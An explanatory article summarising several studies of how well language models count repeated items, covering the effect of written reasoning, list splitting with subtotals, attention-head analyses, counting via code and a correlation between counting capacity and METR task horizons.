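In theory, a transformer should count better when it can write down a running total and read it back before the next step. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that, under ideal assumptions, this would let a transformer count perfectly. But in early tests reported in *Transformers need glasses!*, accuracy at counting ones fell quickly as sequences got longer, even when the prompt asked for steps or included worked examples.

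Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking that the setting took effect. The median change in counting capacity was zero, though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. For the middle half of the models, the change ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Seven models increased their capacity by more than half, and two lost more than a third.

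In 16 of the 77 models, reasoning used up the 8,192-token limit. Dai and Fan repeated those tests with four times the token limit, and the median change rose only from zero to one item. Ten of these models still did not reach a clear counting limit, so their true gains could be larger.

The researchers also used a language model to help examine 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible steps. In 247, the model counted items as it wrote them, without keeping them matched to the prompt. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual sequence. Others stopped at a round number, which may explain some of the preferred answers. Visible reasoning can be an incomplete or summarised record of a model's computation, so these figures describe only the text.

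### Why notes may not help with identical items

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model cannot link its notes to particular items when the items are identical. In a list of different fruits, the note "mango, 7" shows where to continue, but in a row of a's, "40 so far" does not show which "a" comes next.

Results on other tasks support this explanation. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 had a counting capacity of 89, but it could follow a chain of 299 links in which each word points to another, and keep a running total through 320 lines of additions and subtractions, the longest list in the test. Each link or line contains text the model can use to find its place.

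The researchers also asked models to track objects as they swapped locations, with each swap on its own line. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could follow, and the median increase across all 13 was a factor of 4.6. Reasoning increased their counting capacity by a median factor of only 1.07.

Identical items still differ in position, which models have access to. When Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 5 to copy the sequence of a's into a tool call, it copied up to 448 items exactly. If it could number each item as it copied, it could also count to 448, about five times its measured counting capacity. Numbering may make copying harder, since the numbers break up the pattern. Still, the result suggests that the difficulty comes partly from how models write out their intermediate steps, as well as from the items being identical. Asking for a numbered copy would test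 this.

### Counting distinct records in a long text

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* finds that reasoning helps models count distinct records in a long text. It compared reasoning with direct answers in 12 open models or pairs of closely related models, using texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens that contained 1 to 20 records. In the shortest texts, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20. Averaged over all lengths and counts, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

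Long texts remained difficult. The table shows accuracy with five records:

| Model | Text length | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1,000 tokens | 36.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20,000 tokens | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1,000 tokens | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20,000 tokens | 16.7% | 70% |

When a model reasons, it lists the records one by one instead of reading many at once, and before each new entry, some attention heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. The task becomes a series of searches, so if each search fails with probability γ, the chance of finding all N records is

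(1 − γ)^N

If a model has a 2% chance of missing each record (γ = 0.02), it would find all the records 90% of the time when there are 5 and 67% of the time when there are 20. Each search is also more likely to fail in a longer text. These estimates are rough because they assume that errors are independent.

The running count is also clearer when the model reasons in writing. In Qwen3 8B, the activation at the end of each entry the model listed identified the entry's position 98% of the time, compared with 46% for records in the original text when the model answered directly. This comparison overstates the difference in internal counting because it included only reasoning in which the model had numbered the entries, so the activations could reflect a number the model had just written. The researchers report that key parts of the mechanism also appear when a model lists the records without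 numbers.

### Splitting a list and adding subtotals

Written steps can also help models count identical items if the list is divided into marked parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used vertical bars to divide lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". They asked models to count each part, write down the subtotals and add them. The parts had 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can count higher.

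The table gives the accuracy for the longest lists in each test:

| Model | Items | No bars, answer only | No bars, with steps | Bars, answer only | Bars, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

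The combination of bars and steps worked best for all five models. Hasani and colleagues say that steps alone bring no notable improvement. This is true of most of the models, but steps alone tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. The comparison also favours the lists with bars, because their prompt specified exactly how to write each subtotal, while the prompt for lists without bars included only an instruction to count step by step. A fairer comparison would have the model divide the unmarked list into small groups itself.

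Even when a list is split into parts, accuracy still falls as the list gets longer. Qwen2.5 7B was right 95% of the time on lists of 11 to 20 items, which usually have two parts. Lists of 41 to 50 items have at most eight parts. If each part were as easy to count as in the short lists, accuracy would stay above 80%, but it fell to 24%. Most of the errors came from the subtotals rather than the addition, so a part seems to be harder to count when there are many others around it.

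### How subtotals reach the final answer

The researchers used CountScope, which Hasani and colleagues introduced in their earlier study of fruit lists, to find the subtotals inside Qwen2.5 7B. They found that the model's count restarts after each bar. The last comma in each part reliably carries the number of items in that part, and the last item often does too. Each part is short enough for the model to count without writing anything down.

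This restart also explains why dividing a list with bars can reduce accuracy when the model doesn't write out its steps. A model that answers with the highest count it finds would give the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items with bars but no written steps, 43.6% of Llama 3 8B's errors and 13% of Qwen2.5 7B's matched that number.

When Qwen2.5 7B writes a subtotal, attention heads in layers 19 to 23 attend to the last item and comma of the matching part of the list. Deleting the activations there sharply lowered the probability of the right subtotal. Head 13 in layer 22 mattered most at this stage. For the final answer, the model attends mainly to the subtotals it has written and only weakly to the original list, and head 1 in layer 22 mattered most.

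The researchers then swapped activations between two answers. In their example, one answer had subtotals of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19), and the other had 5, 6 and 3 (total 14). They swapped the activations for the second subtotals, 4 and 6, in layers 18 to 24, and the totals became 21 and 12, as expected. The swap included the position of the written number itself, so it shows where the model gets the numbers it adds, but not whether it uses anything beyond what it wrote.

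### Whether the studies conflict

The results mostly concern different tasks. Scattered records differ from one another, and bars divide identical items into parts that the model can refer to as "part 1" and "part 2". In both cases, each written step directs attention to a particular place. An unmarked row of a's has no such places, and most models gain little from written steps when counting it. Hasani and colleagues found much the same in open models when they asked for written steps without adding bars.

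The items therefore don't need to be distinct, since the apples in a marked list are all the same. It seems to matter more that the model can find the right place for each step and that the count at each step is small.

Some models can partly create these conditions for themselves. In Dai and Fan's tests on open models, reasoning raised the capacity of the two gpt-oss models by 64% and 113%. In their reasoning, these models recounted the sequence and wrote down regular subtotals. DeepSeek V3.2 also gained a lot from reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore help models count unmarked, identical items, but few models use it well enough to count much further.

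### Counting with code

A model that can run code can avoid the limit, since a short program counts characters or words exactly. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) reports that Python code written by coding models completed the paper's counting tasks perfectly.

However, if the model copies a long sequence into the code, it may change the number of items before the program counts them. Claude Sonnet 5 began to duplicate material beyond 448 items, and Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped whole blocks beyond 420. Passing the program a file or another reference to the original text avoids this problem.

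### Counting capacity and longer tasks

Dai and Fan suggest that counting tests a broader ability to keep track of something that changes at every step, which long projects also require. They compared models' counting capacity with their task horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's task horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

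Across 24 models, the rank correlation between capacity and task horizon was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. It was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for general capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. The result also remained significant after they corrected for having looked at 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance finding more likely.

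Counting capacity may also help predict a model's time horizon, meaning how long a task it can handle, but this is less clear. Adding capacity to the general index raised the R² of predictions from 0.81 to 0.90, but the uncertainty interval for this gain includes zero. The horizon can also grow without better counting. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, it rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600. The later Opus models would be a stronger test because their capacity fell sharply, but the comparison did not include them.

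Dai and Fan call the link between counting and long tasks a hypothesis, and say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for such tasks. In practice, a model working on a long task can usually write down its progress and use tools, which the counting test either does not reward or does not allow.
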